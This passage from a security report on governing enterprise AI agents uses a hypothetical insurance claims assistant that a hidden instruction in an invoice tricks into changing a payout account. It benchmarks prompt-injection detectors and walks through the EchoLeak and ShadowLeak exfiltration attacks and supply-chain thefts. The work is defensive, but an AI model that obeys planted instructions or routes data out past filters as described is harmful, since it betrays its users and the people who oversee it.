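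Blocking an action can be less drastic than shutting the system down. When an action is blocked in Claude Code, the agent looks for another way to do the task, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Tallam proposes further options, including changing the details of an action, reducing the agent's permissions and reversing an action afterwards. The insurer's software could save the assistant's note but drop the change to the bank account. If the change had already gone through, the insurer could restore the old account number before the next payment run.

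### Why rare attacks produce so many false alarms

Suppose the insurer's AI systems handle 100,000 interactions a day, 10 of which are attacks. A detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless interactions (its false positive rate).

It finds 9 of the 10 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless interactions, which is about 1,000. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is:

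9 / (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 out of 100 alerts are therefore false, even though the detector correctly classifies 99% of harmless events. If an analyst spends five minutes on each alert, the day's alerts take 84 hours. The insurer would need ten or eleven analysts working eight-hour shifts every day of the year to find nine attacks a day.

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision | Work a day at five minutes an alert |
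|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8% | 9 hours |
| 0.01% | 10 | 47% | 1.6 hours |

If the detector with the 1% false positive rate found all 10 attacks instead of 9, its precision would rise only to 1.0%. Reducing the false positive rate would raise precision far more, because there are almost 10,000 harmless interactions for every attack.

The insurer assumed that a detector would cost $100,000 a year, including the time staff spend on its alerts. If that time costs $50 an hour, the alerts alone would cost about $1.5 million a year at a false positive rate of 1%, and about $29,000 at 0.01%. Ten attacks a day is also a high figure for an insurer of this size. With one attack a day, the precision of the detector with a 1% false positive rate would fall below 0.1%.

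These calculations apply to alerts that people read. If software blocks an action and the agent finds another way to finish the task, a false alarm may delay the task by only a few seconds.

### Getting more from the same alerts

A company can reduce the burden of reviewing alerts by combining weak signals before anyone looks at them. One failed tool call means little, but a failed call, an unusual search and a sign-in from a new address within ten minutes deserve attention. The company can also put alerts about its most important assets first.

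Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured the effect of combining signals in a simulated company with 200 staff and about 415,000 events a day. Most of the simulated attacks targeted ordinary computer systems, but some aimed to steal AI models. Rules that matched single events found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alerts a day. Another method added up signals about the same person, device or program and gave less weight to signals that fired often. It found 63% of the attacks and raised 11 false alerts a day.

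The simulated logs were complete and well linked, so a real company should expect worse results. The best version of the method found 97% of the attack types that existed when Canale tuned the rules, but only 30% of the types added later.

A language model can sort the remaining alerts, but it may discard real attacks. When Canale let models close any alert they classified as harmless, this removed about 90% of false alerts. It also removed between 31% and 44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected from the analysts' queue.

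A stricter arrangement worked better. The most serious alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only when it reported high confidence. False alerts fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and none of the 25 attacks that depended on the model's decision were missed, but in three new simulations 4 out of 23 were missed. The insurer could use a model to close minor alerts, but any alert about a changed bank account should go to a person.

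### How well do detectors of prompt injection work?

Liu tested fifteen downloadable detectors and two general language models acting as judges on three public test sets. Two of the sets, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate agents that do office work and customer service. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from both to get tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, then planted published attacks in some of them. The third set, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code with attacks inserted.

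The table's two false-alarm columns use each detector's normal threshold. For the attack columns, Liu adjusted the threshold so that each detector flagged 1% of the harmless material in that collection.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
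| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |

The best detectors are useful, but a company could easily choose a bad one. PIGuard caught the most attacks on BIPIA but almost none on AgentDojo. At its normal threshold, its false alarms would also have interrupted 60% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks.

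PIGuard's training data explains the contrast. It included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, though not the attacks Liu used in the test. Mozilla.ai had judged PIGuard effective in a November 2025 comparison, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, based on BIPIA's emails and tables. Horizon-Labs did best on both sets of agent tasks. It was not trained on either, but its developers had used similar material, with attacks inside documents and tool outputs.

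The two language models used as judges caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the agent tasks, fewer than the best specialised detectors did. Both models were small by current standards, and Liu tried only one prompt, so a stronger model with a better prompt might do well.

Other tests have also found that classifiers do worse on unfamiliar data. Fomin, who works for a security vendor, trained classifiers on 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. When the test and training prompts came from the same datasets, a classifier gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. On datasets left out of training, the figure was 91.2%. This is partly because a classifier can learn to recognise the style of each dataset instead of the signs of an attack.

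Harmless text that resembles an attack is particularly difficult for detectors to classify. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested LLM Guard, a widely used free tool, on a set that included such text. The tool caught none of the attacks with the false positive rate fixed at 1%, and 0.3% of them at 5%. The claims department could run into this problem if a policyholder forwarded a scam email and asked whether it was genuine.

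Buyers should therefore be wary of low error rates in a developer's own tests. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which presents a competing product, cites a classifier with a 0.5% false positive rate and attributes such low rates to test data that closely matches the training data.

Results from outside tests of Claude Code's automatic reviewer vary just as widely. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted attacks in records of real coding work, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a Trajectory Labs test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded. But Anthropic also reports that only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against its latest models without the reviewer, so this result reflects the models' own resistance more than the reviewer's performance. In a separate stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, the reviewer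 missed 81% of the risky actions, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

Detection rates fall when attackers adapt to the detector, so Liu treats the rates in that study as upper limits.

Different kinds of detectors catch more when combined. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), fixed rules caught 71% of the errors planted in the work of simulated medical agents, a majority vote of language models caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. These were mistakes, not attacks, but the same reasoning applies to attacks because a rule about bank accounts and a classifier that reads emails are likely to miss different things. Their false alarms also add up, so the insurer should count them for the whole combination.

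### Testing a detector on the company's own traffic

The insurer needs a false positive rate of about 0.01%, and public tests are too small to confirm a rate that low. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, but a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.9% would also flag none of them about 5% of the time. At 0.9%, the insurer would get 900 false alerts a day. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.01%, the insurer would have to test the detector on about 30,000 harmless events and get no false alarms.

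The insurer's AI systems handle 100,000 interactions a day, which is more than enough traffic for this. The insurer could run a detector for a week in logging mode, with no alerts or blocks, and have analysts check a sample of what it flagged. Liu found that false alarm rates were fairly consistent between the two sets of agent tasks, but a detector's success at catching attacks on one set poorly predicted its success on the other. The insurer should therefore also plant harmless test instructions in copies of its own claims emails and count how many the detector catches.

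The trial may also reveal simple improvements. Liu cut PIGuard's false positive rate on AgentDojo from 20.0% to 6.7% by removing the field names from tool outputs before the classifier read them. At its normal threshold, PIGuard still caught almost the same share of attacks. But a 6.7% rate would still give the insurer thousands of false alerts a day, so it would do better to start with one of the detectors that flagged almost nothing harmless.

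## How do the inventory, the risk process and the alerts work together?

Even an accurate alert gives an analyst little information on its own. For example, the insurer's rule might generate an alert that something has used a tool called database_writer to change a payout account. The analyst still needs to know which system made the change, whether changing payout accounts is part of that system's job, and who can switch it off. The inventory and the risk register contain this information, but the analyst can find it quickly only if every record identifies the claims assistant in the same way.

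### One identifier for each asset

Suppose the insurer gives the claims assistant the identifier AI-0017 and uses it in four places.

| Record | Where AI-0017 appears |
|---|---|
| Inventory | As the entry's number |
| Risk register | In a field that names the affected asset |
| Machine identities | In the labels of the model key, mailbox token and database account |
| Logs | In every record of the assistant's activity |

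The log record for the changed bank account might look like this:

```
{
  "asset_id": "AI-0017",
  "request_id": "r-88310",
  "machine_identity": "AI-0017-db",
  "tool": "database_writer",
  "claim": "C-20417",
  "field": "payout_account"
}
```

The request number links the steps of one job, from the incoming email to the database change. The asset number links that job to everything the insurer knows about the assistant. The asset number should stay the same when someone renames the assistant or changes its model, so the assistant's history stays in one place.

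To link each record to an asset, the gateway and the database can record which key signed in, and the logging system can look up that key in the inventory. This is safer than having the assistant's software write the asset number into each record, because a bug or an attacker could make it write the wrong one. The lookup works only if each system has its own keys. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, finds that many agents run on shared credentials or on the permissions of whoever created them, often with no clear owner. Investigators may then be unable to tell whether an agent is misbehaving or doing what somebody configured it to do.

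The identifier shows only whose key was used, so a thief with the database key would also appear in the logs as AI-0017.

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), a paper from Alphabet's security division, calls for an industry standard that would tie every agent action to a particular agent, the person controlling it and a task. The claims assistant often works with no person present, but the insurer could still record the claim number as the task and take the responsible person from the inventory.

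### Four flows of information

With a shared identifier, news about an asset in one record can update the others.

| Event | What the insurer does |
|---|---|
| Monitoring picks up an AI asset that is not on the list | Creates an inventory entry and looks for an owner |
| A detector raises an alert | Shows the analyst the asset's purpose, owner, permissions and open risks |
| An asset gets a new permission, tool or model | Reviews its risks again |
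| An incident occurs | Changes the risk's rating, treatment or approver |

When a request reaches the gateway with a key that is not in the inventory, the insurer can let it through and create a provisional entry, or refuse it. Refusal makes the inventory a safeguard, but would also stop legitimate work if the inventory were out of date. The insurer could start by refusing unknown keys only for systems that hold medical or bank details.

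The meaning of an alert depends on the system's purpose, which is recorded in the inventory. A changed bank account would be routine for a system that updates payment details, but not for one that writes notes.

The company can review a change only if it finds out about it. The six cyber agencies recommend logging changes to identities and privileges, according to the trade site TechInformed. Model changes are easier to miss. When Bandara and colleagues tested AI Trust OS, their product for tracking a company's AI, they found an application that requested its model by a name ending in "latest". Such a name lets the supplier change the model unannounced. The insurer would need to compare the model version in each response with the one in the inventory, and start a review if they differ.

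A wider permission, a new tool or a new model version should go back to the security team. If an engineer narrows a permission, a log entry is enough, since reviewing every change would waste time.

### One alert on the claims assistant

Suppose the repair invoice with the hidden instruction arrives one morning in December. The engineers have until 31 January to narrow the database account's access, and the chief risk officer has accepted the risk until then. The insurer's rule on changed fields raises an alert but does not block the change. The next payment run is at 6 p.m.

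| Time | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 9:14 | The assistant changes the payout account on claim C-20417, and the rule raises an alert | Nobody, because the rule is automatic |
| 9:20 | An analyst sees the assistant's purpose and high risk class, and treats the alert as urgent | Analyst |
| 9:30 | The analyst opens the stored email and finds the hidden line | Security shift lead, who permits access to the text |
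| 9:35 | The analyst revokes the database key | Analyst, with authority the head of claims gave in advance |
| 9:50 | Staff restore the old account number and process new claims by hand | Head of claims |
| 11:00 | An engineer searches for other payout accounts the assistant has changed | Security shift lead |
| 2:00 | The insurer works out whether it must notify a regulator or the policyholder | Legal team |
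| Two days later | Engineers create a database account that can only add notes, and repeat the October test with the new invoice included | Lead engineer |
| Three days later | The assistant restarts with a new key | Chief risk officer |
| The same day | The security team updates the inventory and risk register | Chief risk officer, who accepts the remaining risk |

The analyst has to find out whether the assistant made the change or a thief used its key. The shared identifier makes it easy to check the assistant's log for a tool call that matches the database change. If there is one, the assistant made the change. If not, someone probably used the key from elsewhere, and the insurer has to find out how they got it.

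Revoking the key makes sense in both cases. The inventory shows that only the assistant uses it, so nothing else will stop working. The assistant will still be able to read email, but not change claims. An engineer should confirm that its next attempt to write fails. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a customer-support agent that relies on saved permission decisions instead of checking each request. A system built that way might keep working after its access is withdrawn.

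The security team needs this authority in advance because the head of claims could be in a meeting until the afternoon. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that when AI risk has no clear owner, chief information security officers (CISOs) may take the blame for incidents they had no power to prevent. At the insurer, the security team can stop the assistant, but only the chief risk officer can accept the risk of restarting it.

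Many companies would respond more slowly. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 600 CISOs by the security vendor Trellix, in which detection and response took 15 hours on average. At that speed, the insurer would finish its response just after midnight, six hours after it had paid the attacker.

### Updating the risk register

The register has an entry for an outsider obtaining medical and bank details, but before the incident nobody had listed the risk of an outsider redirecting a payout. The security team adds this as a separate risk with the same asset number.

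The incident also affects the old entry, because the hidden line could just as easily have been a request for medical reports. Suppose the team had considered rates of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.8 leaks a year equally likely, which averages 0.35. It now treats this attack as a leak, the only one in a year. If attacks happen independently, the chance of exactly one in a year at a rate of *λ* is *λ*e^(−*λ*). The team reweights each of its three estimates by this chance.

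| Leaks per year | Weight before | Chance of exactly one in a year | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 16% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 36% | 63% |

The average rises from 0.35 to about 0.57 leaks a year. Both figures fall within the insurer's "occasional" band, so the rating in words would not change. But with the narrower database account and document search, each leak would cost $0.5 million, and the expected annual loss would rise from $175,000 to about $283,000. This is more than the $250,000 that the head of claims may accept. Under the plan in the register, the risk would have passed to the head of claims after January, but it now stays with the chief risk officer.

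### Which alerts to read first

The inventory can also help analysts decide which alerts to read first. The detector with a 1% false positive rate raised 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day. Suppose 6 of the true alerts and 40 of the false ones concern systems in the high-risk class.

| Alerts | True | False | Precision | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-class systems | 6 | 40 | 13% | 3.8 hours |
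| All other systems | 3 | 960 | 0.3% | 80 hours |

One analyst can read 96 alerts in an eight-hour shift. An analyst who read them in random order would find an average of 0.9 attacks a day. An analyst who started with the systems in the high class would find all 6 attacks on them in the first half of the shift and have time to read 50 other alerts.

The drawback is that 3 real attacks are left waiting. With only one analyst, most of them would never be reviewed, because another thousand alerts arrive the next day. If the analyst picked the 50 other alerts at random, they would include one of these attacks about every six days, and about 19 would occur in that time.

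A better detector would avoid this trade-off. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, one analyst could read every alert in little more than a shift. Ranking is useful when the company cannot get the rate that low.

Ranking also makes inventory mistakes more harmful. If the security team had trusted the incomplete description on the assistant's intake form and given the assistant a low class, its alerts would have joined the 80-hour queue. An unlisted asset has no class, so the insurer should treat it as high until someone reviews it; otherwise, shadow AI would get the least attention.

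The data a system holds may be a poor guide to its importance. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an attacker who compromises a scheduling component, uses it to control a customer-support agent, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The insurer should therefore also rank a system by what an attacker could reach from it.

### Published designs

Bandara and colleagues' AI Trust OS looks for unregistered systems and checks settings, such as whether the logs hide personal details. A failed check creates a task with an owner, a severity and a suggested fix. When someone closes the task, the software rechecks that part of the system.

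Bandara and colleagues report one test run, on 6 April 2026, in a workspace called Acme Financial Services. They describe it as a representative company, although Acme is a common placeholder name. During the run, a scan of the cloud account found a model that nobody had declared. They report no case in which reading monitoring records, the central idea of the design, revealed an unlisted system.

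The software gave the workspace a score of 61 out of 100 and predicted 84 if the company fixed its four critical problems. Bandara and colleagues call this prediction accurate but do not report that anyone fixed the problems and measured the score again.

Among 2,847 monitoring records, the software found 43 email addresses and 112 full names that should have been hidden, which is a useful warning for any company that logs prompts. Bandara and colleagues say that the software never takes in prompt content, but it is hard to see how it could count the names and addresses without reading the text of the records.

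In the more ambitious *Beyond Zero*, Valente and Zalewski propose a "world model", a live record of who each person and agent is, how sensitive each file is, and what everyone is working on. AI would build it from staff records, project plans and past activity. The system would do much of its reasoning in advance so that it could judge each action without a noticeable delay. It could allow the action, refuse it or issue a challenge, such as asking for a manager's approval. If the risk looked serious enough, it could cut off the person's or agent's access.

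In one example, a salesperson prompts an agent called SalesGenie, which tries to open a confidential strategy document. Older checks on the person, the agent and their devices let the request through. The new system detects that the document is unrelated to the salesperson's accounts. It asks the salesperson to confirm the request and then to get approval from the team that owns the document. When the salesperson fails to do so and a review of recent activity raises further concerns, the system cuts off their access.

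This example is hypothetical, and Valente and Zalewski report no measurements. They expect software to make the vast majority of decisions to cut off access, so its error rate would matter. They write about having to authorise tens of millions of machine-driven actions a second. At ten million a second, a system that wrongly interrupted one action in a billion would do so 864 times a day.

The world model would also require close monitoring of staff. In another example, the system detects an administrator looking up basic questions in a separate window and treats this as a sign that someone else may be using the account.

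*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) concentrates on the evidence a company should keep. For the changed bank account, this would include the version of the rule that applied, the decision, the time and the name of anyone who approved an exception. An investigator could then reconstruct what happened without relying on anyone's memory.

| Design | What its developers measured | What they only propose |
|---|---|---|
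| AI Trust OS | One run on one workspace, which found 1 undeclared model among 4 active ones and 15 problems in total | Accurate forecasts of a company's future score |
| *Beyond Zero* | Nothing reported | A live model of people, agents and resources that guides each access decision |
| *AGL-1* | Nothing, since it is a reference model | A shared set of controls and evidence records |

### AI security posture management

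Vendors sell some of these functions as AI security posture management. "Posture" means how a company has set up its systems, as opposed to what happens on them from minute to minute. A typical product connects to a company's cloud accounts, lists the models, agents and datasets there, and checks their settings against a set of rules. It then ranks the problems, with a public storage folder of training data, for example, near the top.

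At the insurer, such a product could report that the assistant's database account can change any field. It could not report that the assistant only needs to add notes unless someone had recorded this. It also would not detect the change at 9:14 unless the vendor had combined it with a monitoring product.

Large platforms increasingly sell these functions together. According to Sure, who draws on the vendors' own descriptions, Google offers a registry, identities and a gateway for agents. Microsoft's Agent 365 offers similar features, and Amazon sells tools for agent identity, monitoring and filtering. IBM's product maps each AI asset to the policies, risks and controls that apply to it, which is close to linking an inventory to a risk register.

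A list of features does not show how many assets a product misses, or how many of its warnings matter. The insurer could find out during a trial by creating 20 harmless test assets, some with deliberately bad settings, and counting how many the product finds. If it found 18, its true detection rate for assets like these could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. The test assets should include some outside the vendor's own platform, where a product is most likely to miss assets.

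### Is discovery worth much without enforcement?

LaPorte (2026), in *How to move from AI discovery to AI enforcement*, raises a common objection to this work: "Discovery found the AI. Enforcement has to stop it." TechInformed's *A CISO's guide to the AI agents containment gap* describes CISOs who are confident in their monitoring but cannot immediately stop an agent from accessing data. It cites a report by Kiteworks, a data security vendor, which found a gap of 15 to 20 percentage points between companies' ability to observe agents and their ability to control them. Kiteworks has an interest in this finding, but any security team would do well to ask whether its company can stop an agent.

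The insurer's case supports the objection. Its inventory showed that the database account had too much power, and its risk register listed a date for the repair, but the attack still worked because nobody had yet restricted the account. Restricting it sooner would have prevented the attack without any detector.

TechTarget's *Beyond discovery* argues that companies can now find a large share of their shadow AI but face too many decisions to act on it all. It cites a survey of more than 1,000 US workers in which 76% had found their own AI tools instead of using the ones their employer provided. It recommends speeding up approvals and sharing decisions among departments.

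Strict enforcement can also make discovery harder. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports on Amazon's interviews with executives at 128 organisations, 154 executives in all. Some of the organisations still used review processes designed for six-month projects. Some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it.

A company can reduce the delay by reserving full reviews for risky systems. The Brazilian bank Bradesco sorts AI projects by whether they use personal data, run live or in batches, and require a person to stay involved. Each combination leads to a risk level and a set of controls. Suppose the insurer finds 30 new AI tools a month and can review 20. After a year, 120 would be waiting. If 18 of the 30 were low-risk and staff could register them with a short form, only 12 a month would need a full review,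 and there would be no backlog.

More than 30 practising CISOs who met weekly to discuss agents have also proposed an order for the work (Damore, 2026, *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI*). Their meetings resulted in CyberRisk Alliance's *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit* (2026), which advises companies to "treat agents as identities, not tools", with an owner, permissions and logs for each. Under its 90-day plan, companies start with an inventory, set up logging and access standards in the second month, and connect monitoring to the security team's daily work in the third.

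Sure also starts with an inventory but devotes the second month to controlling access to the riskiest systems, and leaves detailed records until the third. This order suits the insurer better, because narrowing the database account's permissions takes little effort and works even when nobody is watching. The insurer should not wait until the second month, though. It needs a complete inventory to find its other dangerous accounts, but it already knows about this one.

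The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. A company has to know about an agent before it can restrict it, and it has to act on its list of dangerous agents for the list to protect anyone. For the insurer, the practical question is how quickly it removes a risky permission after finding one.

### Measuring the workflow

A company can measure how well the parts work together, but most of the measures can mislead.

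| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of assets monitored | Assets that send logs, divided by all known assets | Ignores assets that nobody has found |
| Time from first use to registration | Days from the first log record to the inventory entry | Leaves out tools that are still unregistered |
| Share of alerts with a known asset | Alerts that match an inventory entry, divided by all alerts | A match is of little use if the entry is wrong |
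| Share of changes reviewed | New permissions, tools and models that led to a review, divided by all such changes | Misses changes that no log records |
| Time to stop an agent | Minutes from the alert to a confirmed loss of access | Drills during office hours may be faster than real incidents |
| Time to remove excess permissions | Days from finding a permission to narrowing it | An average can hide one very dangerous account |
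| Overdue acceptances | Accepted risks whose end date has passed | Managers can keep extending the date |

Suppose the insurer monitors 90 of its 150 known assets, or 60%. If it actually has 180 assets, it monitors only 50% of them, and if it has 300, only 30%. It should report the estimated total number of assets next to the percentage, because finding 50 more unmonitored assets would lower the percentage from 60% to 45%, even though finding them is useful.

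Registration times have a similar problem. The insurer might register ten tools in a month, with a median delay of 12 days, while another tool has been in use for 200 days unregistered. Reporting the age of the oldest unregistered tool would reveal this. If the insurer deletes logs after 90 days, it also cannot see when earlier use began, so a tool that staff have used for a year will appear to be at most 90 days old.

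Targets can make these figures less reliable. If the insurer rewards departments for registering tools quickly, staff can meet the target with entries that contain little more than a name. Each month, the security team could pick ten new entries, call the listed owners, and check that they know what the system does and how to switch it off.

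## What would the combined workflow have caught in real incidents?

The December attack on the claims assistant is hypothetical, and it is a favourable case for the workflow because the insurer had already listed the assistant and had a rule for exactly the kind of change the attacker wanted. Five well-documented incidents from 2025 and 2026 are a harder test. For each, the questions are whether the asset would have been in an inventory, whether a risk review would have flagged the weakness, and whether monitoring would have raised an alert in time to limit the harm.

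Investigators have established much of what happened in these cases, but what the workflow would have caught is a matter of judgement. The fairest comparison is with a company that carries out all three practices competently and knows only what was public at the time, since it is easy to write a rule for an attack after reading about it.

### EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw that would let an outsider steal this information by sending an email. Microsoft finalised a fix in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

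The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an indirect prompt injection attack of the same name. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot reads the email and follows the instructions. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains confidential data, and the data leaves the company when the employee's software loads the image, without the employee clicking on anything.

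SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had used the EchoLeak flaw against its customers and that customers did not need to do anything. Because there are no known victims, any answer about what a customer would have noticed is hypothetical.

Suppose the insurer had bought Copilot for its claims handlers. It would have been added to the inventory from the purchase records. A good entry would have recorded that anyone with a handler's email address could send Copilot text, and that Copilot could read the medical reports in the handler's mailbox. Those two facts would have placed it in the high-risk class.

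A risk review would probably have flagged the danger. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, noted that researchers had already found the same pattern in a dozen products. The pattern depends on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out.

The first two conditions are easy to see in Copilot, but a reviewer could miss the third because Copilot appears only to read files and answer questions. The insurer's inventory has a field for the actions a system may take but none for the ways data can leave the system. The insurer should add that field, and the entry should include links and images in the system's answers.

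Even a reviewer who recognised all three conditions could not have repaired Copilot, because only Microsoft could do that. Customers did not know about the flaw between January and May. The insurer could have limited the files Copilot could search, so that a successful attack would reach fewer of them.

Monitoring would probably not have helped. The researchers' attack got past Copilot's classifier for prompt injections, a filter that removed outside links, and browser settings that blocked images from unapproved sites. The outgoing request had to use an approved address to get past the browser settings, so it would have looked like ordinary traffic in the insurer's proxy log.

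A customer may have even less evidence of an attack when the assistant itself can browse the web. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent. The request that carried the stolen data came from the supplier's servers, so it could leave no trace in the customer's browser or devices. The attack succeeded in all of the researchers' repeated tests.

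Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak is somewhat credible, because Microsoft has fuller records of the service than its customers do. But a customer could not easily have checked the statement.

Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). The difference had no practical effect because Microsoft had fixed the service before most customers heard about the flaw. For a flaw that customers had to fix themselves, a similar difference could decide whether the insurer acted within days or weeks.

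### Tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat tool that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many of its customers connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records. Each connection relied on a token. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift's owner, Salesloft, to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts.

According to Krebs on Security (2025), Google's threat researchers found that the theft began as early as 8 August and lasted until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft announced that it had detected a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the existing tokens. It did not say that the tokens had been stolen, and customers learned this only when Google published a warning on 26 August.

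A Google analyst said more than 700 organisations may have been affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. The attackers used a program to automate the theft. They copied records including support cases and customer accounts, then searched them for keys to other systems, such as Amazon cloud accounts. thenote.app's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, which summarises Google's advisory, describes collecting these keys as the attackers' primary aim.

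The tokens already gave the attackers access, so they did not need a flaw in Salesforce or a prompt injection. Attackers could steal from the insurer in the same way, using its customer-service product's token.

A competent inventory would almost certainly have listed Drift, since it appears in both purchase records and app permissions. Whether it would also have listed the token is less certain. If the entry described Drift only as a chat tool owned by marketing, an analyst who read Salesloft's notice might not have realised that every support case was at risk.

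The list of connections also had to be complete. On 9 August, the attackers used Drift's separate email connection to enter a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* advises customers to replace the tokens and keys for every app connected to Drift, not just Salesforce. With linked entries for its machine identities, the insurer could do this in an afternoon instead of having to find the connections during an emergency.

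A risk review could not have predicted the theft from Salesloft, but it could have found two weaknesses on the customer's side. A website chat tool may not need permission to export every support case, and support cases should not contain working passwords. The insurer could have narrowed the token's access, deleted passwords from old cases and, if the service allowed it, restricted the token to the supplier's usual network addresses.

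Monitoring was more likely to catch this theft than it was to catch EchoLeak. A chat tool normally opens a few records at a time, so a bulk export would stand out. The attackers deleted the query jobs they had run, but the logs survived. A company that collected those logs and checked them against a baseline could have noticed the theft before either warning.

A fast response would have mattered a great deal. Suppose a token normally opens fewer than 500 records an hour, and a thief uses it to copy 200,000 records in 30 minutes. If software cut off the token after 2,000 records, the thief would get 1% of them. If the insurer took 15 hours to detect the theft and respond, the average in the Trellix survey, the thief would get them all.

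A late alert would still have helped, because a stolen key works only until somebody cancels it. If the insurer had noticed the theft on 9 August, it could have changed every password in the copied support cases 17 days before Google's warning.

### Malicious versions of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free Python library that lets a program use models from many suppliers through one interface. Some companies also run it as their gateway. On 24 March 2026, attackers used stolen publishing credentials to upload two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. Both versions stole passwords and keys from any computer that installed them.

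LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they used to check their code. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. An alert from Britain's National Health Service, *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, reports that PyPI did not quarantine them until 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. The insurer should use the longer period when deciding which computers to check.

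The attack could reach people who had never chosen to use LiteLLM. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) notes that the package is also installed as a component of popular tools for building AI systems, including DSPy and CrewAI.

Suppose the claims assistant used one of these tools. If the engineers had generated its bill of materials from a lock file, LiteLLM would probably have been on the list. *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an advisory in the public vulnerability database OSV, identifies LiteLLM by its package URL, so the security team could have searched for it in the same way as for claimpdf. Without a lock file, the search would have been much less reliable.

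A bill of materials would also have missed some infected computers. It describes one version of a system, so it would not cover a developer who tried LiteLLM on a laptop that morning. A list made the next day could look clean if the developer had since installed a safe version, although the attackers would still have the laptop's keys. The insurer would need a history of the software installed on each computer.

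Zhou and colleagues' method of reducing false alarms, which traces the functions a program calls, would also have failed against this attack. According to reports that Coopersmith (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, the malicious code in version 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, so a program could trigger it without ever calling LiteLLM. The insurer should not dismiss a warning about a deliberately malicious package based on this kind of tracing.

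Risk reviewers would have had no particular reason to suspect LiteLLM, but bad updates are a familiar danger, and the standard remedy is to "pin" each library to an exact version so that the software does not install new releases automatically. The maintainers report that customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software, were unaffected because the image pinned its libraries.

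Waiting one day before installing new releases would also have avoided the malicious versions, but it would delay urgent repairs, such as the fix for the flaw in claimpdf. The insurer could exempt security fixes that an engineer has checked. It could also reject any package without a matching release in the project's public code, since neither malicious version had one.

According to Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys*, people discovered this attack because a bug in the malicious code made computers crash. Trend Micro thinks the theft would otherwise have continued unnoticed. This is speculation from a company that sells security software, but the discovery did depend partly on luck, and monitoring did not expose the attack as a security team would hope. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes another obstacle. Someone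 closed the public discussion of the problem, and hundreds of bots filled it with spam.

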